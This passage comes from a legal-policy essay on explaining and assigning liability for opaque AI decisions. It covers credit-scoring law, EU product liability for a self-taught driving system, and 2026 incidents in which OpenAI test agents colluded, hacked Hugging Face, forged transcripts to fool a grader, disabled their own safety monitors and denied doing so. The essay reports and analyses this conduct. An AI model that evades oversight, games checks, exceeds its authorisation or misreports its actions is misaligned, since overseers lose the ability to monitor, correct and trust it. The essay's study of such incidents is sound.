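Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it can apply when a person made the final decision with the system's help. The difference is smaller than its drafters expected, because the Court of Justice held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender's choice depends heavily on it. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so someone in CK's position would normally still rely on the GDPR.

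It is hard to say when Article 86 starts to matter. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems just before they were due to begin. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, gives the new date for systems in Annex III as 2 December 2027. But for these systems the omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies, because the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026.

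However, the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 before then. An applicant could answer that the legislators specified which sections to postpone and did not include Article 86.

The lender has a better argument if its system is old. Under the omnibus, if a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules begin, the Act covers its operators only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that bought a scoring program in 2025 and never changed it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. It is unclear whether retraining a network on new data, which can change its features completely,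 would count as a change of design.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rules that implement it, Regulation B, apply whether a person or a program made the decision. The official interpretation from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons but doesn't set how many.

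A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. But America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had not lived there long enough. This is less than the Court of Justice requires. The applicant in the lending example would learn that income mattered but not that she was €5,000 short.

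For a few years the CFPB had specific guidance on complex models. The CFPB (2022) announced that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. A CFPB circular (2023) then concluded that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from the regulator's sample checklist if those reasons did not accurately describe the decision.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty remains because the circulars only interpreted Regulation B, and a lender that gives a false reason can still break the law. But there is no longer an official federal statement that complexity is no excuse, whereas the EU's highest court has said so in a binding judgment.

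The regulator changed Regulation B itself in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three main changes. None concerns refusal notices, but one affects people facing opaque models. Since 21 July, the regulation has no longer recognised the "effects test", which let applicants challenge a policy that harmed one group more than others without having to prove that the lender meant to discriminate. Bathaee expected opaque programs to make intent very difficult to prove, and a notice that says "length of residence" provides very little evidence of it.

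| | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those a program makes on its own, with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | Refusals of credit and similar decisions, however the lender made them |
| What the person can get | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons |
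| Who must explain | Whoever controls the processing of the data | The organisation using the system | The lender |

### Who has the evidence

The organisation that owes the explanation often lacks the technical evidence for it. The phone company refused CK a contract, but D&B had the formula. The GDPR worked reasonably well here because it put the duty to explain on D&B. Article 86 of the AI Act would put that duty on the organisation using the system, which may have bought the program from a supplier and know little beyond the score and the manual.

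The AI Act is meant to deal with this by requiring suppliers to give their customers instructions, including, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. The omnibus postponed that requirement to December 2027, along with the duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in the decision. If Article 86 already applies, a bank may have to explain a decision before its supplier has to help, and the applicant may not know that such a system was involved.

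American lenders have a similar problem with scores they buy. The supplier typically sends a few coded reasons with each score, and the lender copies them into its notice. If the supplier produced those codes with SHAP, the choice of comparison group may have determined whether the notice cites income or a past default. The lender would be legally responsible for a reason it had not worked out and could not check.

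To check it, the lender would need the version of the model used for the decision, the applicant's data as they stood that day, the settings of the explanation method, and permission to run everything again. Suppliers restrict access to their code and overwrite old models, which may happen before a refused applicant complains, so the lender has to secure these things in the purchase contract.

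## The EU Product Liability Directive: compensation without a full explanation

A person injured by a self-driving car has much the same problem as a refused borrower, because somebody else holds the evidence. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, makes it easier for the injured person to win compensation without finding out exactly why the car did what it did. It replaces a 1985 directive, and both make manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products.

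The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. Software now counts as a product, which lawyers used to dispute, whether it is on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

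### A car that learned to drive among copies of itself

The driving system in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of these rules. Apple researchers trained it without any recordings of human drivers.

The Gigaflow simulator ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A single neural network with six million weights controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each road user had to reach a series of points on one of eight maps, which the simulator stretched and flipped for variety. In under ten days, on one machine with eight graphics chips, the network drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving.

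The reward had several parts. In simplified form, it was

reward = a × (goals reached) − b × (collisions) − c × (red lights and stop signs ignored) − d × (straying from the lane) − e × (harsh acceleration or braking)

Every road user had its own random values for these weights, and the network received them as part of its input. A driver with a low c was likely to run red lights, and a few drivers would drive against the traffic. Each driver's input left out the other drivers' values, so the network had to learn to cope with bad driving. After training, an engineer can make the car more cautious or more aggressive just by changing the values.

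People therefore supplied some of the rules of the road through the reward, but no examples of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimal. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, where they count nine terms that somebody had to tune individually.

The Apple researchers tested the network on three benchmarks that other groups had built, two of them based on recordings of real traffic. It beat the best specialised system on all three. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that only five were avoidable and the network's fault. In most of the others, either another simulated car had hit the network's car or the scenario had started with a collision already under way.

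In a longer simulation, the car travelled more than 3 million km on average between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. The comparison is skewed in the network's favour because all the other road users in that simulation were copies of it with their settings adjusted for safety. The researchers also largely left out recognising objects with cameras and other sensors, and they say it is too early to make claims about real roads.

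Later work gives some reasons for caution. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to train a similar system for Tartu, Estonia. The system performed worse than Apple's, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other drivers to cooperate. Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars with a much simpler reward and tested them among recorded human drivers, who could not react to them. The cars caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training reduced this to 0.7%. Self-play can produce driving conventions that work among copies of the same system but confuse people, as it did with clues in Hanabi.

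### A hypothetical crash

Suppose a manufacturer adds sensors to Apple's system and sells it in a car in Germany in early 2027. On a two-lane road, a van accelerates towards the car from behind. The car swerves into the oncoming lane to avoid the van and hits a cyclist, who breaks her leg. This crash is hypothetical, but in one of the researchers' tests, a car driven by the system briefly entered the oncoming lane to avoid an accelerating tailgater.

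Nobody can say why the network made the car swerve instead of speed up. To get compensation from the manufacturer, the cyclist must prove that she suffered damage, that the car was defective, and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless or could have predicted the swerve.

She can easily prove damage, since she has medical bills, lost income and a ruined bicycle. Finding a defendant is also easy. She can sue the carmaker and, if another company supplied defective driving software, that company too. If the carmaker is outside the EU, she can sue the importer. The van driver's behaviour does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her, although her own carelessness might, for example if she was riding at night without lights. In practice she would often claim first from the car's motor insurer, which could then pursue the manufacturer in her place.

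### What makes the car defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, or less safe than the law requires. The court must consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, so it doesn't matter that the engineers expected occasional strange manoeuvres. A warning in the manual would not make an otherwise defective car safe.

The court must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it goes on sale. This would matter if the car had continued to train on its owner's journeys and learned the swerve from them. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product, but not if the defect comes from software they still control, including updates and learning algorithms. If continued learning changes a product substantially, it counts as a new product from that moment,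 and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

The car in the example had finished learning before anyone bought it, so that rule does little to help the cyclist. She might get more help from a *recital*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the binding articles. The European Parliament and Council write there that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable" for the harm this causes. This answers Matthias's responsibility gap fairly directly, at least for compensation.

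But the quoted words have a limited effect. They follow a passage about learning after sale, and they appear in a recital, which cannot override the articles' requirement of a defect. A self-taught car will do many surprising things that are safe, including some that are safer than what a person would have done.

### Getting the evidence

The cyclist starts with very little evidence, perhaps a police report and a video from a passing car. Under the directive, that may be enough to make her claim plausible, and the court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing. The court can also require the manufacturer to present complicated material in a form that is easy to understand.

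She would learn almost nothing from the six million weights. She would learn more from the sensor records, the manufacturer's test results and the values the manufacturer chose for the car's settings. If the manufacturer had set a very low penalty for leaving the lane so that the car would get through traffic faster, a judge could understand that decision without understanding the network.

Disclosure does not require the manufacturer to explain why the network swerved. The court can make the manufacturer compile new documents from the evidence it has, but those documents can't include an explanation if nobody knows it. The directive also doesn't specify whether the manufacturer must provide a working copy of the network. That could decide the case, because the cyclist's expert could use a copy to change the situation and watch how the car responds, as economists did with pricing programs.

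### Presumptions instead of an explanation

If the evidence is still not enough, several presumptions could help her:

| If this is established | The court presumes | In the cyclist's case |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect | Depends on how the manufacturer behaves |
| The car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Possible, if the safety rules for automated cars forbid the swerve |
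| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | A defect | Doubtful, because moving away from a speeding van may be sensible |
| The car was defective, and this kind of harm is typical of the defect | That the defect caused the harm | Easy once she has established a defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Probably her best chance |

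The standard example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A car that drove into a wall on an empty road would probably qualify too. The second presumption also applies if the law required the car to record data about its operation and the manufacturer did not equip it to do so.

The last presumption deals most directly with opaque AI systems. In deciding whether proof is excessively difficult, a court should consider whether the product uses machine learning, and whether the claimant could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The cyclist has to show that the car was likely to be defective, but she doesn't have to describe the network or show how its design makes her case harder to prove. The directive gives no percentage for "likely", but the recitals contrast it with the high degree of probability that national courts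 often demand.

Suppose her expert obtains a copy of the network, recreates the road in a simulator and runs the incident 1,000 times with slightly different speeds and positions. The car enters the oncoming lane in 300 runs, and in 200 of those it could have stayed in its lane without anyone getting hurt. This would be good evidence that the car swerves dangerously when it does not need to. She could then win without anyone explaining the manoeuvre. The court could presume that the car was defective, and then that the defect caused the injury, because collisions with oncoming traffic are the typical result of such swerves.

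The manufacturer has the right to rebut any of these presumptions, and it would not need to explain the swerve either. It could try to show that, at the exact speeds and distances of the crash, staying in the lane would have been worse because the van would have pushed the car into a group of pedestrians.

### Safe compared with what?

The cyclist could still lose, because a court must decide how safe the car should have been before it can call it defective. If her expert's simulations had shown that staying in the lane was usually just as dangerous, she would have no evidence that a defect was likely. Under the last presumption, she does not have to explain the network, but she still has to show that it probably drove worse than the public is entitled to expect.

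The manufacturer might argue that the public is entitled to a car that is safer than human drivers overall. In 30 million km, people would have about 36 reported crashes at the average American rate, while the car would have 10 at its simulated rate of one incident per 3 million km. Nobody has shown that a real car can match that rate. Even if one did, the cyclist could reply that a careful driver would not have swerved into her, however many other crashes the car avoided.

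The directive doesn't specify which comparison to use. If courts look at the overall record, victims of a generally safe system will rarely win. If they look at the particular manoeuvre, a manufacturer may have to pay for mistakes that no human would make, even though its cars prevent many more accidents than they cause. Courts may find the second approach more natural, since they are judging a single accident and most people probably expect a car to stay out of an occupied oncoming lane.

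The cyclist could also compare the car with other automated vehicles. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks and uses self-play, describes a separate safety layer that checks each proposed path for collisions before the truck follows it. Her expert might show that a similar check would have rejected the swerve. She could also point out that, in work by Cornelisse and colleagues, half an hour of human driving data made cars much less likely to hit people and vehicles. But a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one exists. She would have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect such precautions.

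### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Even if the car was defective, the manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the *development risk defence*. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the manufacturer itself knew.

This helps the maker of a self-taught system less than it first appears to. Even if nobody can locate a dangerous habit among six million weights or explain it, engineers can discover it by putting the car in front of a tailgater and seeing what it does. Simulated driving cost the Apple researchers less than $5 per million km. The car typically covered 3 million km between incidents, which would cost less than $15 to simulate, so a manufacturer could afford to look for many rare failures.

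The published research would also count against the manufacturer. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported that one of the collisions in Waymax happened while the car was trying to avoid being hit from behind. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper about another self-play driving system, warns that cars trained purely to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

The defence is more likely to succeed if the fault depends on something the simulator left out, such as how a camera responds to low sun on a wet road. Even then, the manufacturer may have to consider what became discoverable after the sale, because the directive also refers to the period in which the product remained under the manufacturer's control, and a carmaker that can send updates keeps that control.

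Member states can keep existing laws that remove the development risk defence, or introduce new ones for particular types of product if this serves the public interest. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review of national drafts, lists the defence as one of the main points on which the drafts differ. The cyclist's chances may therefore depend partly on which country she was riding in.

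### Losses and countries that the new rules may not reach

The directive compensates people, but not companies, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and loss of data unless it is used for work. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself. It covers financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination only when they come with one of the kinds of damage listed above. The cyclist can recover her lost wages because they result from her injury, but a shopkeeper who lost a day's sales because the crash closed the road could not recover that loss under these rules.

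This leaves out most of the people harmed in the trading, pricing and credit cases. Renters who overpaid lost only money, and the Austrian customer CK lost only the chance of a phone contract. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and the directive would not change that. These people must rely on contract law, competition law or other national rules.

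The directive also needs national legislation to take effect, and the deadline is 9 December 2026. Germany published its new law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that on 4 December Austria had only a ministry draft, with no government bill before parliament. Austria is therefore almost certain to be late. Ireland had not published a draft by mid-2026, and Arthur Cox's *Evolving Product Liability and Safety Landscape* gave no clear date for one.

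If the crash happened in a country without the new law, the cyclist generally could not rely on the directive against a private company. She would have to sue under the old national law. Judges should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. She might also have a claim against the state for failing to act in time, but that would mean a second difficult lawsuit.

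### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove while still requiring fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* lists the proposal's main tools as court-ordered disclosure and a presumption of causation under certain conditions.

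Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of someone who suffers discrimination when an employer uses AI in recruitment. Suppose the employer carelessly ignored the supplier's instructions for checking the program's results. Under the withdrawn directive, the applicant would have had to prove that carelessness, and that the program's output harmed her. If the program was opaque, she might have been unable to prove that the carelessness led to the output, but the court could have presumed that link if it was reasonably likely.

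The proposal would therefore have helped some people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out, including victims of discrimination. It would have applied to careless users of AI as well as manufacturers. It would not have helped someone harmed by a program when everybody involved had been careful.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. Shortly before, the American vice president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that this may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports that some lawmakers and member states tried to save it. The Commission formally withdrew it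 on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026), and the EU still has no general liability law for AI.

Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing "legal uncertainty" and a "Wild West approach", according to the law firm Wiggin. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, he had earlier acknowledged that the proposal overlapped with the new product liability rules, but thought those rules left enough gaps to justify it. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg and AI Liability* takes the opposite view, that ordinary civil law and the revised product rules should be enough. That is plausible for the cyclist but much less so for a job applicant, who has no physical injury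 to blame on a defective product and must prove fault, or whatever else national law requires, without any of the new presumptions.

### Should manufacturers pay for what they cannot predict?

The European Parliament and Council say that liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. The cyclist gained nothing from the car, while its manufacturer made money by selling it and can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers by including it in the price.

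Making manufacturers pay without proof of fault can also give them a stronger reason to prevent crashes. Suppose that a manufacturer expects its cars to cause 20 crashes costing €100,000 each, and that a safety layer costing €1 million would prevent 15 of them. If the manufacturer has to pay for every crash, it will buy the safety layer, because it saves €1.5 million in compensation. Under a fault-based rule, it has the same reason to buy the layer only if it expects a court to find out that the layer was worth buying, and a court may never find this out if the system is opaque. A fault-based rule could even reward manufacturers for knowing less about their own products, because they could more easily say that they had not foreseen the crash.

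A safety layer or a lower speed limit can prevent crashes that nobody has imagined in detail, so Bathaee was too pessimistic in objecting that developers cannot take precautions against harm they do not foresee. If no precaution would help, strict liability still gives the manufacturer a reason to sell fewer cars or to wait until it understands them better.

Critics can reply that waiting also harms people. If a car causes 10 crashes where human drivers would have caused 36, it prevents many injuries, but its manufacturer has to pay for the 10 crashes and receives nothing for the 26 it prevented. If the bill is large enough, it may keep a useful product off the market. Lower motor insurance premiums would reduce the problem if they made buyers willing to pay more for the car, but this takes time and depends on insurers trusting the figures.

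The directive is a compromise between these positions. It requires a defect, so a court has to ask whether the public was entitled to a safer car, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer should have designed it differently. The development risk defence also spares manufacturers from paying for some of the harm that was hardest to foresee. They therefore have less incentive to look for unknown dangers than if they had to pay for every injury their products caused.

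Insurance may be harder to arrange for self-taught cars than for human drivers. Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent of each other, but every copy of a network has the same faults, so a bad update could cause hundreds of similar crashes in a week. National law cannot cap what the manufacturer would owe. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice aimed at German insurance brokers, warns that existing business policies may leave gaps under the new law, though its publisher has an obvious interest in getting brokers to review them. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance when it evaluates the directive.

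Small companies have the most reason to worry, because one serious claim could bankrupt them. Januschewsky, who runs a small business in Austria and is about to test his own app with other users, thinks the directive matters more than the AI Act for small firms that build software. The directive allows a manufacturer that uses a small company's software as a component to agree not to recover compensation from that company. But the injured person can still sue the small company directly, and no contract can take that right away.

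## The 2026 OpenAI agent incidents: finding out why an agent acted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models that wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could read what they wrote during the attack. After a self-driving car crashes, by contrast, investigators have little more than sensor records and the millions of weights in the car's network.

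### A test that reached another company

OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do without them. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

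In its technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July and says its agents downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, but OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats this delay as one of the main findings.

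### What the investigators had

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at its offices and worked mainly from the agents' messages and about 1,300 *transcripts*. A transcript records what one agent did and includes its chain of thought. They traced a sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

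Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two datasets, and a third summarised a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR never caught the model lying about the evidence but was not confident that it would have noticed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called this method "laughably unacceptable" if the models were scheming together. METR argues that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI help, which is probably true but does not make the results more reliable.

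The agents had also falsified some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, misreported the agent's actions at least once. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries.

The agents forged records of their actions and the results, but showed little interest in changing their written reasoning. When they gave a motive for tampering, it was to fool an automatic grader, and they very rarely wrote about deceiving people. This reverses the usual situation, in which investigators can rely on the record of what a system did but have to be careful with the reasons it gave.

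The reasoning was readable, but with difficulty. Much of it was in half-sentences, and METR marked passages where it was guessing at the meaning. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 excerpts word for word, so outside readers have to rely on paraphrases for the rest.

Investigators could not test the main model, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the best test of an explanation, an experiment like the economists' forced price cut. An investigator could have given the model a solvable task, or hidden the other agents' messages, and seen whether it still joined the attack. OpenAI has kept the model in restricted storage, so someone could still run that experiment in a secure setting.

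### Why the agents attacked

METR chose 100 attacking agents that joined at the busiest time and had its analysis agents classify the reasons the attackers gave in their reasoning. Each attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grading program, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' records | 89 |
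| Getting credentials or computing resources to share | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Doing a job that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely, but the figures fit the rest of its account. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, and wrote that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about the grader that would help them fool it.

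OpenAI was not running that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, which means much of the effort they put into the attack was based on a mistake about how OpenAI would mark the test.

Agents often wrote that they were going beyond their instructions. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one reasoned. Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a person, and none that tried.

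Written reasons can be untrue, but OpenAI also has some evidence that does not depend on the agents' honesty. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were among those 198 and 7% were among the other 700. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

This strongly suggests that the impossible tasks mattered, but it doesn't show exactly how. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer. An agent with an impossible task keeps working for longer, so it has more time to find the board. Impossibility might have directly led agents to cheat, or it might have done so mainly by giving them that extra time.

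The setting also affected how the models behaved. In preliminary experiments after the incident, their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products.

### How training may have produced the behaviour

The agents' reasons don't explain why OpenAI's models respond to an impossible task by attacking another company. OpenAI looked for an explanation in the models' reinforcement learning records and found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow. It took control of the underlying computer, changed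 the time and was rewarded too.

As with R1-Zero, the reward reinforced whatever had led to the right result. OpenAI found that agents cheated more and probed the surrounding systems more during training runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks agents learned the value of cooperation from a tool that let them work together with permission, and then started cooperating without permission.

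This account is believable, but it comes from the company with the most at stake, and nobody has tested it independently. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would let outsiders run the models, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data. The inquiry would ideally include *ablation* tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These tests could show whether the rewarded cheating caused the attack or just increased alongside it.

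The models had also learned from human text, and no source shows how much that contributed to their behavior compared with reinforcement learning. Their knowledge of software flaws presumably came largely from what people had written. When agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, they wrote about fairness, altruism and sacrifice, which are common themes in human writing. OpenAI plans to change both kinds of training. The incident is therefore poor evidence that systems become harder to explain as they move away from human data, and if anything, human language made an explanation possible.

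### Unexplainable, or unread?

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the two reports, argues that the main model looked unreadable because nobody read it. This is largely true of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI monitored the chains of thought of its internal coding agents, but had focused less on research tests like this one. It says the monitoring in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That comparison is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Still, agents that write openly about cheating are not hard to catch if their reasoning is monitored.

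Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs. In May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the affected system failed, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, made repairs, and restarted the tests two days later. The managers responsible for handling such incidents had not understood how important the messages were.

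Henry points out that neither report uses the word "interpretability", which refers to the study of a model's internal workings. He gives an example of such work finding something that transcripts alone could not have shown. Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It never did, but in more than 80% of them its output included a suspicion that it was being tested. Researchers then altered its internal activity to weaken what they took to be its awareness of being tested. After some of these changes, the model misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases, while random changes had no such effect.

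It might not have worked on the Hugging Face agents. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing methods struggle with long chains of thought and with agents in complicated settings. The investigators have explained the July attack fairly well in terms of goals and circumstances. There is no sign that anyone has tried to explain it from the model's internal activity, so it is unknown whether anyone could.

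### The October cases

OpenAI has much less of an explanation for two October incidents during ordinary internal coding work. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes both. On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent repairing a testing system switched off security alerts. Its instructions told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. On 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

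OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid being monitored. The headline of Zorz (2026), *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, suggests the second, but Zorz writes that the reason is still unknown.

OpenAI could try to tell the two explanations apart, because they predict different behaviour. If the first agent treated the alerts as forbidden messages, it should leave them on when its instructions allow messages. If it tends to avoid monitoring, it should sometimes turn them off anyway and give another reason. The second case is harder to explain because the agent denied what it had done. It may have lied, or it may have lost track of its actions and given an answer that seemed likely. Rerunning the task would show how often the agent removes the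 monitor, but not whether it lied to the programmer.

Monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack, but these cases also make that July conclusion less reassuring, because monitoring can't be relied on if agents switch it off during routine work. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents start software with monitoring turned off.

### Who answers for a test

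OpenAI was clearly behind the July attack, since it trained the models, chose the tasks, switched off the safeguards and ran the test. It is harder to find a legal rule that would make OpenAI pay. The EU's new product liability rules would not help a company attacked by an unreleased model.

Hugging Face could claim that OpenAI was careless. The decision not to stop the run on 27 June might be its best evidence, and a judge could assess it without understanding neural networks. OpenAI could answer that it had repaired the known faults and that the agents then found an unknown one. But the harm only has to be of a foreseeable kind, and by July OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents might get out of a test. The amount of compensation is less certain, since American courts often limit claims for carelessness that causes only financial loss. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging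 Face might also have a claim under their contract.

Criminal law fits less well, because laws against hacking usually require someone to have entered a system knowingly and without permission. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", which would be strong evidence against an employee, but the law does not treat a program as having a guilty mind. OpenAI says it did not know about the attack. Intent is just as hard to prove here as with Bathaee's share-trading program, even though the Hugging Face agents wrote down their strategy in English, because an explanation of what an agent was trying to do does not show that any person intended it.

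A court or legislature could avoid both problems by making companies strictly liable for dangerous tests, so that a developer would pay for an escape whether or not anyone could explain it. American courts already apply strict liability to blasting with explosives, because it can injure the neighbours however careful the crew is. Testing hacking agents with their safeguards off is arguably similar. The main objection is that these tests exist to find out how dangerous a model is, and a company that fears liability may run fewer of them. The company could also spend more on isolating the tests, which would be the purpose of the rule.

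Liability might also make companies less open. OpenAI gave METR over a thousand unredacted transcripts without a court order, and those transcripts would be useful to a claimant's lawyer. METR admits that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A law requiring disclosure after a serious incident would make access to evidence depend less on companies' goodwill.

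### Accountability and unreadable models

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Winter and O'Keefe (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. They call the July attack a "conspiracy" and point to later reports of similar behaviour by Anthropic's and Google's agents. They conclude that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that leave people unable to scrutinise it.

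The Hugging Face investigation supports their argument about evidence. If the agents had not written out their reasoning, METR would have had only a list of actions, some of them falsified, and no good way to tell an attempt to cheat on a test from an attempt to steal data for some other purpose. A company that builds a model whose reasoning is harder to read would also leave less evidence for anyone who sues it.

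But readable reasoning matters more for some kinds of accountability than others. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused the damage, and network records might be enough. Chains of thought matter more when a court has to decide whether the company was careless, and most of all when engineers try to prevent a repeat. Lawmakers could also let courts presume fault when a developer has chosen a design that nobody can monitor, so that the missing evidence would count against the developer.

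### The argument in Brussels

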